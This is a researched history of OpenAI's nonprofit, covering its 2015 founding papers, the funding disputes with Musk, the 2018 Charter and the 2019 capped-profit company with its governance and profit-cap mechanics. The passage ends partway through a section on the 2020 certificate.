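# The role of OpenAI's nonprofit, from the 2015 founding to the 2023 board crisis

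## What the nonprofit was set up to do in 2015

OpenAI, the American company behind ChatGPT, began in December 2015 as a nonprofit research laboratory. Its founders included Sam Altman, then head of the startup accelerator Y Combinator; the entrepreneur Elon Musk; Greg Brockman, formerly chief technology officer of the payments firm Stripe; and Ilya Sutskever, a machine-learning researcher from Google. In 2019 the nonprofit set up a for-profit company under its control, and in November 2023 its board used that control to dismiss Altman as chief executive. He returned within days. The nonprofit has been called the OpenAI Foundation since October 2025. *Built to benefit everyone*, by its board chair (Taylor, 2025), valued its stake in the company at about $130 billion.

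Nobody has quite settled what the nonprofit is for. It could carry out research itself, control the development of artificial general intelligence (AGI), or receive money and give it away. OpenAI defines AGI as highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work. The founding documents mostly cover research and also allow the nonprofit to give money away. They contain almost nothing about control as a separate role, although the founders had discussed it.

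### What a charity is in American law

An American charity has to satisfy both federal and state law. Section 501(c)(3) of the federal Internal Revenue Code exempts an organisation from income tax if it exists only for charitable, educational, scientific or similar purposes. Donors can usually deduct their gifts from their taxable income. In return, nobody may keep the charity's profits for themselves. The charity can pay its staff reasonable salaries and end the year with a surplus, but it has to use the surplus for its charitable purpose.

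OpenAI, Inc. is a nonstock corporation created under Delaware law, so it has no shares and no owners. Nobody can sell it, draw a dividend from it, or buy enough of it to replace the board. A charity's directors owe their fiduciary duties, the legal duties of loyalty and care, to the charity and its purpose, whereas the directors of an ordinary company owe them to the company and its shareholders. Donors get no stake in the charity, however much they give.

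This leaves a problem of enforcement. Shareholders who lose money have a reason to sue a bad board, but humanity, the beneficiary OpenAI names, cannot sue. State attorneys general oversee charities instead, and can investigate them or take their directors to court. OpenAI answers to the attorneys general of Delaware, where it is incorporated, and California, where it operates. *The Untold Nonprofit Story of OpenAI*, by the nonprofit-law scholars Aprill, Chan Loui and Horwitz, argues that with so much money at stake, some government authority has to stay alert. *OpenAI Conversion Sheds Nonprofit Purpose Without Justification*, by Chan Loui and Horwitz, says the law lets a charity abandon the purpose that governs its assets only in extraordinary circumstances. The exact wording of that purpose therefore matters much more than the wording of a company's mission statement would.

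### The founding papers

Jonathan Levy filed OpenAI's certificate of incorporation, the public document that creates a Delaware corporation and states its purpose, on 8 December 2015. The nonprofit's lawyers sent a copy to California's attorney general with OpenAI's *Initial Registration Form* (2017). The specific purpose in the certificate is to "provide funding for research, development and distribution" of AI technology. The results are meant to serve the public, and OpenAI is to try to open-source its technology "when applicable". The certificate sets no test for when this applies, so in practice the board decides.

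The certificate's fifth article irrevocably dedicates the corporation's property to the stated purpose and bars directors, officers and other private persons from taking any of the income or assets. If the corporation dissolves, whatever remains after its debts are paid must go to another tax-exempt charity or to a government body for public use.

This text mentions neither AGI nor safety. The better-known purpose, that AGI should benefit all of humanity, was added to the certificate only in 2020. *Not for Private Gain* (2025), an open letter to the two attorneys general opposing OpenAI's plans to restructure, quotes the 2020 wording.

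Three days after Levy's filing, Brockman and Sutskever introduced OpenAI to the public as a "non-profit artificial intelligence research company". Sutskever was research director, Brockman was chief technology officer, and seven more scientists and engineers were founding members. *Documents show OpenAI's long journey from nonprofit to $157B valued company*, an Associated Press article, reports that OpenAI's 2016 application for tax exemption included plans to train an AI agent to play many different games, build a robot for housework and develop software that could follow complex instructions in ordinary language. The Internal Revenue Service (IRS) granted the exemption on 3 November 2016 and backdated it to the day of incorporation.

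| Date | Paper | What the nonprofit does | What it shares |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 December 2015 | Certificate of incorporation | Provides funding for AI research, development and distribution | Open-source technology "when applicable" |
| 11 December 2015 | Public announcement | Carries out research with its own staff | Papers, blog posts and code, with encouragement to publish; any patents |
| 4 January 2016 | Bylaws | Has power to make grants | No provision |
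| 1 September 2016 | Application for tax exemption | Carries out research; plans no role in commercial products | Research free to the public; software under open-source licences |
| August 2017 | California registration | Is a "scientific research organization" | Its "plans and capabilities" |

The funding wording and the research wording are legally compatible. A charity that pays its own scientists is funding research, and the certificate lets the corporation do anything lawful for a Delaware nonprofit to pursue its purposes. The announcement is probably the better guide to what the founders intended, since Musk and Altman were exchanging drafts of its opening lines on the day of Levy's filing. But the certificate legally binds the assets, and its wording is loose enough to fit an organization that only gives out money and does no research itself.

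From the first month, the ninth article of the bylaws also empowered the nonprofit to make grants and give other financial help for the purposes in the certificate. The board kept ultimate control over every grant, could refuse any request, and could later withdraw its approval and put the money to another use within those purposes. Such articles are common in charities' bylaws, and nothing in the announcement or the California form suggests that anyone at OpenAI expected to run a grant programme.

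In the founding announcement, Brockman and Sutskever wrote that AI should be "as broadly and evenly distributed as is possible safely", according to the copy that Conn (2015) posted that day in *OpenAI Announced*. A contemporary report, MIT Technology Review's *A Billion-Dollar Effort to Make a Kinder AI*, has the same words. The page that OpenAI (2015) now keeps under the original date omits "safely" and doesn't note the change. This may be only a copy-edit to fix a clumsy phrase, but "safely" put a condition on spreading the technology and was the nearest thing to a safety limit in the announcement's statement of aims.

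### Control before there was a company

In 2015 the nonprofit and the laboratory were one legal body, so there was no separate company whose AI development the nonprofit could control. The same directors oversaw the money, the researchers, the code and any decision to publish. Under the bylaws, a board of one to seven people managed all the corporation's powers, and the president ran its business "subject to control of the Board".

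The founders had thought about who should make decisions about dangerous technology, though. Habryka's *OpenAI Email Archives*, which compiles messages released through Musk's later lawsuit and OpenAI's replies to it, includes a proposal Altman sent Musk on 24 June 2015. A foundation would own the technology and use it "for the good of the world". When it was not obvious what that meant, five people would decide: Musk, Bill Gates, the eBay founder Pierre Omidyar, the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and Altman himself. Musk replied, "Agree on all."

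By November the plan had become more specific. In an email that OpenAI (2024) published in *Elon Musk wanted an OpenAI for-profit*, Altman told Musk that the bylaws would require the board's consent before releasing "any technology that potentially compromises the safety of humanity". The researchers' employment contracts would refer to the rule. The bylaws that the board adopted six weeks later cover audit committees, conflicts of interest and the directors' legal costs, but have no clause on releasing technology.

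Without Altman's clause, the board could still have stopped a release under its general authority. But the clause would have required staff to bring a dangerous release to the directors, and the directors to respond. Its omission meant that the board controlled the technology only through the ordinary authority any board has over its own organisation.

The board was also quite different from both of Altman's plans. The 2017 California form lists Musk, Altman and Chris Clark, the nonprofit's president, as directors. It does not list Gates, Omidyar or Moskovitz. It also omits Sutskever, whom Altman had named for a seat in November 2015.

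### Why a nonprofit, and what the papers left open

The founders' public reason for making OpenAI a nonprofit was that it would not need to earn a return for investors. Brockman and Sutskever wrote that it could therefore "build value for everyone rather than shareholders" and, when human-level AI came within reach, put a good outcome for all ahead of its own interest. Higginbotham (2015), in *Elon Musk, Amazon Create Artificial Intelligence Research Center*, drew the implied contrast with companies such as Google and Facebook, which often shared their research but let commercial interests guide it. She also doubted that a group drawn so heavily from the technology industry could speak for everyone else.

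In private, the founders were blunter about Google. In his first email to Musk on the subject, in May 2015, Altman wrote that AI was probably coming anyway, and that if so, it would be good for someone other than Google to get there first. He suggested a structure in which "the tech belongs to the world via some sort of nonprofit". Musk gave jurors a similar reason in 2026, testifying that he had worried about safety and had not wanted companies like Google alone to control the technology, according to Bloomberg's *Musk Put on Defensive Over His Financial Commitment to OpenAI* (2026). The founders' proposed remedy was to distribute AI widely. "We want AI to be widespread," Musk told the journalist Steven Levy at the launch, in an interview quoted in the Future of Life Institute's *Should AI Be Open*.

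Recruitment mattered too. Musk wrote to Altman that the whole point of the announcement was to attract top talent. A promise to publish appeals to academics, though by January 2016 Sutskever was already telling the other founders that OpenAI should become less open as AI got closer. The nonprofit still paid well. In February 2016 Brockman put the founding team's pay at $275,000 a year plus a small slice of Y Combinator stock. Altman wanted the researchers' financial upside not to depend on what they built. Musk thought the stock made their incentives less clear.

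The same complaint led Musk to question the whole structure. On 20 November 2015, less than three weeks before the incorporation, he told Altman that it was "probably better to have a standard C corp with a parallel nonprofit". A C corp is an ordinary taxable company with shareholders. The founders set up only the nonprofit, and did not seriously return to the idea of a company until 2017. American charities may own businesses, and although the founders knew a company was possible, they put nothing in the certificate or the bylaws to stop the nonprofit from forming, owning or investing in one.

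The tax application comes closest to such a promise. In it, OpenAI indicated that it had no plans for joint ventures with profit-making organisations, and wrote that it did "not plan to play any role in developing commercial products or equipment". It also intended to keep ownership of any intellectual property it developed. These were statements of intention, and Andrew Steinberg, a nonprofit lawyer, told the Associated Press that a charity whose plans change must report the change on its annual tax returns, which he said OpenAI had done. In September 2016, about two weeks after the application, Altman sent Musk draft terms under which Microsoft would provide $60 million of computing for $10 million, and OpenAI would test Microsoft's tools and help promote them. This was a supplier's discount rather than a joint venture, but OpenAI always had some dealings with business.

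Under questioning in 2026, Musk acknowledged that no contract set the terms of his gifts. Bloomberg's *Musk Says No Contract Dictating His Early Donation to OpenAI* (2026) reports that he had relied on the founding mission and his reading of the corporate charter. "If you make a nonprofit, it's a nonprofit," he said. On 18 May 2026, according to Fortune's *Jury rules against Elon Musk in suit against OpenAI* (2026), the jury found that he had sued too late, and the judge dismissed the claims without ruling on what the founding had promised. Judging by the documents alone, his case looks weak if the promise was never to form a company, but much stronger if it was to keep using the nonprofit's assets for its purpose, because the fifth article of the certificate of incorporation commits OpenAI to that.

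### The money

OpenAI announced that its funders had committed $1 billion in total. The funders were Altman, Brockman, Musk, the LinkedIn co-founder Reid Hoffman, Jessica Livingston of Y Combinator, the investor Peter Thiel, Amazon Web Services, the Indian technology firm Infosys and YC Research, a nonprofit offshoot of Y Combinator. Altman and Brockman had planned to raise $100 million, but Musk thought that would sound "hopeless" next to the budgets of Google and Facebook. He told them to announce $1 billion and said he would "cover whatever anyone else doesn't provide."

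Some of the press reported the pledge as money already given, including Higginbotham, whose launch-day report mentions "the $1 billion donated". The nonprofit received far less than that. According to OpenAI's *OpenAI and Elon Musk* (2024), Musk gave under $45 million and everyone else together gave over $90 million, for a total of more than $130 million. Its assets at the time of the tax application included a $10 million loan from Altman.

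Musk's share is harder to pin down, partly because he has given several figures. In 2023 he wrote on Twitter that he had donated $100 million, then told CNBC that it was "on the order of $50 million". Reporters at TechCrunch could trace only $15 million, according to The Tribune's *Musk never donated $100 mn to ChatGPT developer OpenAI*. The Next Web's *Musk loses OpenAI lawsuit* puts it at about $44 million between 2015 and 2017. When OpenAI's lawyer repeatedly asked him in court whether he had given anywhere near $1 billion, Musk answered, "In strict monetary terms, I contributed $38 million." Rent may explain part of the difference. He testified that he gave $5 million a quarter and for some time also paid $3 million a year for OpenAI's main office, according to The Verge's *After I received these reassurances* (2026). His sworn figure of $38 million is compatible with OpenAI's ceiling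 of $45 million, and the true figure most likely lies between them.

Musk suspended the quarterly payments in 2017. Altman testified that the laboratory was then running "on a shoestring". The Verge's *Musk suspended his quarterly donations in 2017* lists Amazon Web Services, the game developer Gabe Newell, and the foundations of Hoffman and Moskovitz among OpenAI's major donors. In 2018 the nonprofit set out to raise $100 million but got slightly less than $50 million. Its expenses that year were $51 million, according to tax filings that Fortune (2026) cites.

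## The 2017 talks about a for-profit and the 2018 Charter

By the summer of 2017, OpenAI's leaders had decided that donations would not pay for the computing power they needed. They tried to set up a company with Musk but could not agree on who would control it. Musk then stopped donating and later left the board. In April 2018, two months after he left, OpenAI published the Charter, a statement of principles that sets out its purpose but does not specify what kind of organisation should pursue it.

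### Why donations looked too small

Sutskever made the case in updates he sent Musk in June and July 2017, which OpenAI later published. He argued that AI breakthroughs had consistently come from models that took seven to ten days to train, because researchers lose track of slower experiments. Hardware therefore limited the size of a useful experiment. Until recently, a big cluster had only let a laboratory run many experiments at once, which he thought was of little value, so a university could keep up with Google. But engineers had now learned to link hundreds of GPUs, the chips that train neural networks, and run a single experiment 100 times bigger in about the same time. He estimated that the smallest cluster that could compete had grown 10 to 100 times.

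OpenAI had 600 GPUs, and he estimated that Google Brain, one of Google's AI laboratories, had around 100,000. He wanted 5,000 as soon as possible, which would cost up to $12 million to buy and $5–6 million to run over the next year. A charity could afford that, but he expected hardware spending to rise exponentially every year and thought that AGI would ultimately take under $10 billion of hardware. In a court filing, OpenAI (2025) put all the donations it received from 2016 to 2020 at about $133.2 million, and $10 billion is about 75 times that. The $10 billion was a guess, and in the same email he also expected robotics to be "completely solved" within three years.

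Musk accepted the argument. On 13 July Brockman texted Shivon Zilis, Musk's liaison with OpenAI, that Musk thought a nonprofit had been right early on but might no longer be. A week later Brockman proposed to Musk that OpenAI be a research nonprofit until the end of 2017, then a for-profit that also made hardware from 2018, and later, at an unknown date, a government project. In August OpenAI's software beat top professionals at a one-on-one version of the video game Dota 2. Musk wrote that night that the win was "the triggering event" for the next step.

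### Who would own and run the company

Nobody in the published messages objected in principle to forming a company. On a September call, Musk said he wanted to move from the nonprofit to something "essentially philanthropic" that would be a B-corp or an ordinary company. The founders used "B-corp" to mean a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company whose directors must weigh a stated public benefit alongside the shareholders' interests. Sutskever had considered keeping the nonprofit beside an ordinary company, but he preferred a new entity "beholden to the mission". Musk agreed, and added that the nonprofit should still exist "in some form". The notes of the call appear in OpenAI's *The truth Elon left out* (2026), which rightly criticizes Musk's lawyers for quoting "essentially philanthropic" without the surrounding discussion of companies.

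Under this plan the mission would have moved into the company, and the nonprofit would have had no obvious job.

The founders fell out over equity and control. On 4 September Zilis reported that Musk sounded "fairly non-negotiable" about holding 50–60% of the equity. In an email on 13 September Musk asked for the right to appoint four directors, with three seats for Altman, Brockman and Sutskever and none for the nonprofit. He wrote that he would "unequivocally have initial control of the company, but this will change quickly", and expected his influence to fall to about 25% as the board grew to 12 or perhaps 16 people. He also wanted to be chief executive. On 15 September his wealth manager registered a public benefit corporation called Open Artificial Intelligence Technologies, Inc.

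Musk gave much the same account under oath. Ortutay (2026) reports in *Elon Musk tells his side of OpenAI's beginnings* that Musk compared the plan with Tesla, his electric-car company, where he began with a majority and now holds about 15%. OpenAI replies that nothing guaranteed he would give up his majority on the board. The email partly supports both sides. Musk clearly expected his share of the votes to shrink, but adding a director would have required the consent of all but one of the existing directors, so his four appointees could have kept the board at seven indefinitely.

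Altman told the jury he had also worried about what would happen to this control after Musk's death. Axios' *Altman and Musk put AI trust on trial* summarises his testimony as saying that Musk wanted his children to inherit it. Bloomberg Government's *Altman Testifies About ‘Hair-Raising’ OpenAI Chat With Musk* quotes Altman recalling a more tentative remark from Musk: "maybe I should pass it to my children".

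On 20 September Brockman and Sutskever sent Musk and Altman an email headed "Honest Thoughts". They wrote that they had been ready to accept, but had then realised that the structure gave Musk a path to "unilateral absolute control over the AGI". Musk had said he did not want such control, but the negotiation had convinced them that control mattered a great deal to him. They feared an "AGI dictatorship". They had doubts about Altman too, and asked why the title of chief executive mattered so much to him and whether AGI was really his main motive. They admitted that the prospect of a financial return in two or three years had been driving their own decisions.

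Musk replied nine minutes later that discussions were over. He said the others could start something of their own or continue OpenAI as a nonprofit, but he would stop funding it until they made a firm commitment to stay. Altman answered that he remained "enthusiastic about the non-profit structure!"

### Brockman's journal and Musk's departure

By OpenAI's account, Zilis relayed in early October that the commitment Musk wanted was two more board seats for himself and promises from Brockman and Sutskever not to quit for a time and not to poach staff. They never agreed. Musk then argued for merging OpenAI into Tesla, which would have given it an immediate budget of $1 billion, but the team did not want to work at Tesla. In "Honest Thoughts", Brockman and Sutskever had already objected to buying a chip start-up through Tesla, because Tesla's duty to maximise shareholder returns did not fit OpenAI's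 mission.

Brockman weighed the choices in a private journal, which Musk's lawyers obtained for the lawsuit. On 6 November 2017 he ranked a B-corp with suitable controls first, a well-funded nonprofit second, and quitting to start something new third. He preferred even the nonprofit to Tesla. Musk's case relied on lines from the same entry. Brockman wrote that he could not say "we are committed to the non-profit", because "if three months later we're doing b-corp then it was a lie". He wrote that if they did form a company, Musk's story would "correctly be that we weren't honest with him in the end", and that it would be "pretty morally bankrupt" to take the nonprofit from Musk and convert it without him.

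Musk's side reads this as a plan to deceive a donor. OpenAI replies that Brockman was deciding whether to accept Musk's terms, and did not accept them because he thought it would be deceptive to do so and form a company later. It adds that Musk and his staff knew about the preference for a B-corp. *How Elon Musk left OpenAI, according to Greg Brockman* recounts that at the trial, Brockman connected the November entries with a plan he and Sutskever had discussed to remove Musk from the board.

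OpenAI's explanation fits the line about a lie, which is a reason for not making a promise. It fits the word "correctly" less well, since Brockman was conceding that Musk would have a fair complaint. In another entry, which Fortune (2026) dates to September 2017, Brockman asked, "Financially, what will take me to $1B?" Together with the admission in "Honest Thoughts", this is good evidence that he was thinking about personal gain, though not that it decided the matter.

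The judge, Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers, did not decide between the readings. According to Law360's *Musk Fails To Block OpenAI From Turning Into For-Profit Entity*, in March 2025 she called the founders' emails "highly suggestive" but not enough for an injunction, and noted evidence that Musk had considered a conversion himself. In January 2026 she sent the case to trial. ChatGPT Is Eating the World (2026), a blog on AI litigation, quotes her finding that the journal "could be read to suggest" an intent to deceive. Her order also lists assurances about the nonprofit that Altman and Brockman gave in late 2017 and early 2018. *Personal diary of OpenAI’s Brockman revealed to US jury in Musk lawsuit* (Yuan, 2026) reports that Brockman told the jury he had never committed to Musk to keep OpenAI a nonprofit. His testimony is consistent with those assurances only if a "commitment" means the formal terms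 he refused. The jury did not settle this, because it found that Musk had sued too late.

For a few months the founders tried to fund the nonprofit. Brockman thought it needed at most $150 million for 2018. According to his notes, Musk complained that he had not expected to provide 70% of the cash, and predicted that donors would "run to the hills" when they saw the $10 billion. OpenAI says that in January 2018 Musk backed an initial coin offering, a public sale of digital tokens, to raise $10 billion through a for-profit subsidiary. By 31 January he had rejected the offering as a threat to OpenAI's credibility and told the others that they were on "a path of certain failure relative to Google".

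Brockman answered the same day that he had found some appetite for donations and a "very large appetite for investments". He still thought they should try their best to remain a nonprofit. He called the moral high ground "our biggest tool", and wrote that "our fiduciary duty should be to humanity" and that OpenAI should not "destroy the world in a down-to-the-wire race". Musk said goodbye to the staff on 20 February, telling them he would pursue advanced AI at Tesla, which he thought was the only way to raise enough money. He left the board the next day.

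### What the Charter commits OpenAI to

Two of Brockman's phrases from January became commitments in the Charter, which OpenAI publishes on its website. The Charter is not a contract and has no enforcement clause. It is also not a public filing like a certificate of incorporation, which American lawyers often call a charter.

The Charter defines OpenAI's mission as ensuring that AGI benefits all of humanity. OpenAI will try to build safe AGI itself, but will also consider the mission fulfilled if its work "aids others to achieve this outcome". The mission is therefore defined by a result, whereas in 2015 the founders had described what OpenAI would do, such as fund, conduct and publish research. The Charter defines AGI in terms of "most economically valuable work", but doesn't specify how to measure that or who decides when a system qualifies.

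Only the Charter's mission sentence later gained legal force, when the nonprofit added it to its certificate of incorporation in April 2020. The same amendment changed the nonprofit's aim from seeking to "open source" the technology to seeking to "distribute" it.

"Our primary fiduciary duty is to humanity," OpenAI wrote in its 2018 Charter. Publishing this did not change the directors' legal duties or give the public a right to sue. In the next sentence, OpenAI said it expected to need "substantial resources" and promised to minimise conflicts of interest among employees and "stakeholders", but not to eliminate them. This wording leaves ample room for a for-profit subsidiary, which OpenAI decided to create in 2018, according to its court filing.

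The Charter committed OpenAI to stop competing with, and start helping, any "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" that came close to building AGI first. OpenAI feared that the last stage of AGI development would become a race with no time for precautions. It said a typical trigger might be a better-than-even chance of success in the next two years, and that it would work out the details in case-by-case agreements.

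This is the Charter's most unusual promise and the one that would require the largest sacrifice from OpenAI. It is also easy to escape, because OpenAI would have to estimate a rival's chances from the outside and could always judge the rival's values or safety work inadequate. No rival is a party to the promise, so none could sue to enforce it before signing an agreement. OpenAI did not say who would make the decision, though it could have. Some other vagueness was unavoidable, since nobody in 2018 could know which project might get close or what help it would need.

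**Technical leadership.** The Charter states that OpenAI "must be on the cutting edge of AI capabilities", because policy and safety advocacy alone would be insufficient. In July 2017, Sutskever had listed "the best AI results each year" as the first of OpenAI's needs, ahead of hardware, staff and money. This aim is in tension with the fear of a race, since a laboratory that insists on staying at the front gives others a reason to hurry. Nobody outside OpenAI could enforce the aim, but competition for staff and investment gave OpenAI reasons to pursue it anyway.

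In the Charter, OpenAI said it published most of its research but expected to publish less because of safety and security concerns. It also expected sharing safety, policy and standards research to become more important. The Charter set no minimum amount of research to publish, so it left the board as free to restrict publication as the phrase "when applicable" in the certificate of incorporation did.

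The Charter does not contain the words "nonprofit", "board" or "director". It gives the nonprofit no power to decide that AGI has arrived, that a conflict of interest is too great or that a rival is close enough to AGI for OpenAI to help it. This hardly mattered in April 2018, because OpenAI was still one legal entity and its directors could order the staff to follow any principle they liked. Investors in the 2019 company had to accept that the Charter came first, but this requirement was in their contracts rather than in the Charter itself.

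### The mission in the tax returns

A charity must also describe its mission in its annual return to the IRS, which can use the description to judge whether the charity still deserves its tax exemption. Willison (2026) extracted OpenAI's wording for each year in *The evolution of OpenAI's mission statement*.

| Return for | Mission statement |
|---|---|
| 2016 | Advance digital intelligence to benefit humanity as a whole, "unconstrained by a need to generate financial return"; help the world build safe AI; openly share "plans and capabilities" |
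| 2018 | Drops the sentence on building AI within a larger community and sharing openly |
| 2020 | Drops "as a whole" |
| 2021 | Build general-purpose AI; "develop and responsibly deploy" safe AI, in place of helping the world build it |
| 2022 | Adds "safely" before "benefits humanity" |
| 2024 | Ensure that AGI benefits all of humanity |

The 2018 deletion fits the Charter's warning about publishing less. The later returns are less consistent with the Charter, because from 2021 to 2023 OpenAI told the IRS that its mission was to build the technology, while the Charter allowed for someone else to build it.

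The 2024 return, filed in late 2025, dropped both "safely" and the phrase about financial return. The Week's *OpenAI has deleted the word 'safely' from its mission* (2026) takes this as a sign that OpenAI now ranks profit above safety. A more mundane explanation is that someone copied the purpose from the 2020 certificate, which never included "safely". The loss of the financial phrase is harder to dismiss, but that phrase had already described OpenAI poorly for years.

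### Where the Charter stands now

The Charter is still on OpenAI's website, but in April Altman (2026) published five newer principles in *Our principles*: democratization, empowerment, universal prosperity, resilience and adaptability. Euronews (2026) treated the Charter and the new page as older and newer versions of one document, though Altman neither mentions the Charter nor withdraws it. In June, OpenAI (2026) stated in its public policy agenda that the five principles guide its work.

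Altman's page includes neither a fiduciary duty to humanity nor a stop-and-assist commitment. The closest passage says OpenAI expects that it will sometimes need to work with governments, international agencies and "other AGI efforts" to solve serious safety problems "before proceeding further". That could mean a pause, but it would not require OpenAI to stop competing. Altman also promises to be transparent about when, how and why the principles change, but does not explain what became of the 2018 commitments. The nonprofit, which the Charter does not mention, appears in the new principles as a source of resources for dealing with the risks of AI.

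The California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025), the agreement that let OpenAI restructure as a public benefit corporation (PBC), requires the company to publish the Charter, "which describes the principles the PBC will use to execute the Mission". Disputes go to the San Francisco Superior Court, so for the first time a public official can go to court over the Charter itself. However, the firm obligation is only to publish it. California could argue that OpenAI also agreed to follow the Charter, but the case would be uncertain because the wording is descriptive. Amending the Charter is not among the changes that the agreement says need the nonprofit's approval or advance notice to the attorney general.

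## The capped-profit company of 2019 and the nonprofit's control of it

On 11 March 2019, OpenAI announced OpenAI LP, a for-profit company that would take investors' money while the nonprofit kept control. OpenAI (2019) said it expected to invest billions of dollars in computing and staff over the coming years, and knew of no existing legal structure that would let it raise more capital and still put its mission first. In a later interview quoted in *Not for Private Gain*, Altman said OpenAI had needed "some of the benefits of capitalism, but not too much".

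### How the nonprofit ran a company

OpenAI LP was a limited partnership, a kind of business in which a general partner makes the decisions and limited partners share the profits but take no part in management. Investors and employees became the limited partners. OpenAI described the nonprofit as the general partner, though formally that was OpenAI GP LLC, a company the nonprofit wholly owned. The nonprofit's board therefore controlled the company no matter how large a share of the profits an investor bought.

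Most of the staff moved to OpenAI LP, which continued the nonprofit's research and employed about 100 people working on AI capabilities, safety and policy. From then on, "OpenAI" referred to the company, and the nonprofit was called "OpenAI Nonprofit". The nonprofit was to govern the company, run educational programmes such as Scholars and Fellows, and host policy initiatives.

OpenAI's *Return of Organization Exempt From Income Tax* for 2020 lists the language model GPT-3 among the nonprofit's accomplishments "through its control of" OpenAI LP. But of the $10.9 million the nonprofit itself spent on programmes, $10.25 million was grants. Nearly all of the grant money went to UBI Charitable, which supports work on universal basic income. Other programme expenses came to about $615,000.

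Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, testified in May 2026 that he knew of no full-time employees at the nonprofit before March 2026, and of no grants it had made or research it had produced, according to GeekWire. The nonprofit's 2020 tax return lists grants and 11 employees, three of whom worked 40 hours a week for it, so he was probably unaware of them.

### Who could vote

To keep investors' interests from influencing the board, OpenAI allowed only a minority of directors to hold a financial stake in the partnership at one time. Directors with a stake could not vote on decisions where the limited partners' interests might conflict with the mission, including decisions about any payout to investors and employees.

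The board had eight members in March 2019. Altman, Brockman and Sutskever worked for the company. The other five were Hoffman, Zilis, Adam D'Angelo of the question-and-answer site Quora, Holden Karnofsky of the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, and the technology entrepreneur Tasha McCauley. At most three of the eight could hold stakes, so at least five could vote on a payout.

The rule covered only stakes in the partnership. Hoffman's charitable foundation was one of the first investors. Zilis received $200,000 from the nonprofit in 2020, and in that year's tax return OpenAI counted four of its eight directors as independent, one short of a majority. The IRS test covers pay as well as ownership. In May 2023 Altman told the Senate that the board "remains majority independent" and that independent directors held no equity. The tax return and his testimony may both be accurate, because they concern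 different years and different tests, but a director without equity can still depend on the company for a salary.

The announcement also did not specify who would decide whether a conflict existed. In practice the directors decided, and only the board could elect or remove them.

### The profit cap

Each limited partner's contract capped the partner's total return at a multiple of the sum invested. The nonprofit owned any return above that cap. Altman had explained the reasoning in an interview, saying that if OpenAI built AGI it might capture all the future value in the universe, and that this was "for sure not okay for one group of investors to have".

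Returns for first-round investors were capped at 100 times their investment, and anything above an investor's cap would go to the nonprofit. Suppose, as in Chicago Booth's *Profit or Purpose?*, that an investor put in $10 million. The investor could receive at most $1 billion. If the stake would have paid $1.5 billion without a cap, the nonprofit would get $500 million. If it would have paid $900 million, the investor would keep all of it and the nonprofit would get nothing.

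Very few investments return 100 times the money, so under the first-round cap the nonprofit would have received nothing in almost every ordinary outcome, including ones that made the investors rich. OpenAI designed the cap for a world in which one company earns more than any company ever has, so the nonprofit could not plan on the money. It could begin large-scale philanthropy only after extreme success, and until then it had to live on donations, which fell from $33.6 million in 2019 to $2.7 million in 2020.

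"100x" is also a poor description of the later deals. OpenAI negotiated the cap separately with each investor and expected the multiples to fall. By 2021 Altman was describing the cap as "single digits now", according to the post *Info on OpenAI's "profit cap"*. A lower multiple helps the nonprofit because its share begins sooner. On a $10 million investment capped at seven times, the nonprofit's share would begin once returns reached $70 million.

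A later change worked in the opposite direction. The Economist's *Non-profit motives*, published in November 2023, reported that the cap would rise by 20% a year from 2025. If the increases compound, this is what happens to the $10 million stake when it would have paid $1.5 billion:

| Yearly increases so far | Most the investor can receive | Left for the nonprofit |
|---|---|---|
| None | $1 billion | $500 million |
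| One | $1.2 billion | $300 million |
| Two | $1.44 billion | $60 million |
| Three | $1.73 billion | Nothing |
| Four | $2.07 billion | Nothing |

At 20% a year, the cap would double in just under four years. Once a stake had reached its cap, its value had to grow faster than that for the nonprofit to gain anything from it. The Economist notes that the company could reinvest all its profits until it achieved AGI, a freedom meant to protect the mission from impatient investors. With a rising cap, however, each year of reinvestment also raised the amount those investors could eventually take, at the nonprofit's expense.

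OpenAI had not publicly acknowledged the increase, but evidence at the 2026 trial supports the report, at least for Microsoft. According to GeekWire, Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, sent its board a memo in January 2023 that projected a return of $92 billion on a total investment of $13 billion. A footnote gave a 20% annual increase from 2025. Bloomberg's *Microsoft Targeted $92 Billion Return on Early OpenAI Investment* (2026) calls the figure a target, but the footnote suggests that it was Microsoft's cap. If so, the cap averaged about seven times the investment, which fits Altman's "single digits". Four annual increases would have raised it to about $191 billion.

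The bar for the nonprofit was therefore very high, though perhaps not out of reach. Zvi Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Moves To Complete Potentially The Largest Theft In Human History* cites the Bloomberg columnist Matt Levine's estimate that the old caps went up to about $272 billion. By May 2026 OpenAI was valued at $852 billion, according to OPB's *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk* (2026). The comparison is rough, because a valuation is not a payout and OpenAI had removed the caps by then.

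### "In the spirit of a donation"

All investors and employees signed agreements that the company's duty to the Charter came first, even if it cost them some or all of their stake. OpenAI printed these terms in large purple boxes at the start of the paperwork. By 2023 the capped-profit company was OpenAI Global, LLC, and OpenAI warned investors more bluntly in its operating agreement. They could lose their money, and it would be wise to view an investment "in the spirit of a donation", since it was hard to know what role money would play after AGI. The company's duty to the mission and the Charter took precedence over any obligation to make a profit. It might never make one, and it could put all its cash flow back into research.

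Legally, this was still an investment, because the investor got a capped claim on profits, which a donor does not. The notice limited what the investor could complain about. By default, the managers of a Delaware company of this kind owe duties to the company and its investors, but Delaware lets the parties change those duties by contract. In a follow-up letter in 2025, Not for Private Gain pointed out that OpenAI's operating agreement did so, putting the charitable mission above all else. An investor who had signed it would have had great difficulty suing over the board's decision to delay a profitable product or give up a payout for the sake of safety.

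None of this could make the board act. The notice protected directors who put the mission first, but investors had no reason to sue directors who put profit first, and the public was not a party to the contract. It would be up to the attorneys general to take action against those directors under charity law. The notice also didn't guarantee future funding. Investors who disliked a decision had no claim over money already spent, but they could refuse to put in more.

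Aestas, LLC, whose members included employees, was a different company in the group, and its agreement of 10 April 2023 is separate from OpenAI Global's. The notice in Aestas, LLC (2023) has similar language about the mission and profit, but the agreement's terms for members are much stricter. Members could not transfer their interests or withdraw without the company's consent, and withdrawing did not entitle them to any payment. A departing member who did not sign a general release of claims within 60 days would lose all of their units.

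### The 2020 certificate and the chain of companies

In April 2020, a year after creating OpenAI LP, the nonprofit replaced the purpose in its certificate of incorporation, which had been to fund research, with the AGI mission. The mission suited the new structure better because a charity that has handed its laboratory to a company does little research itself, but can plausibly claim to pursue a good outcome from AGI by controlling that company.

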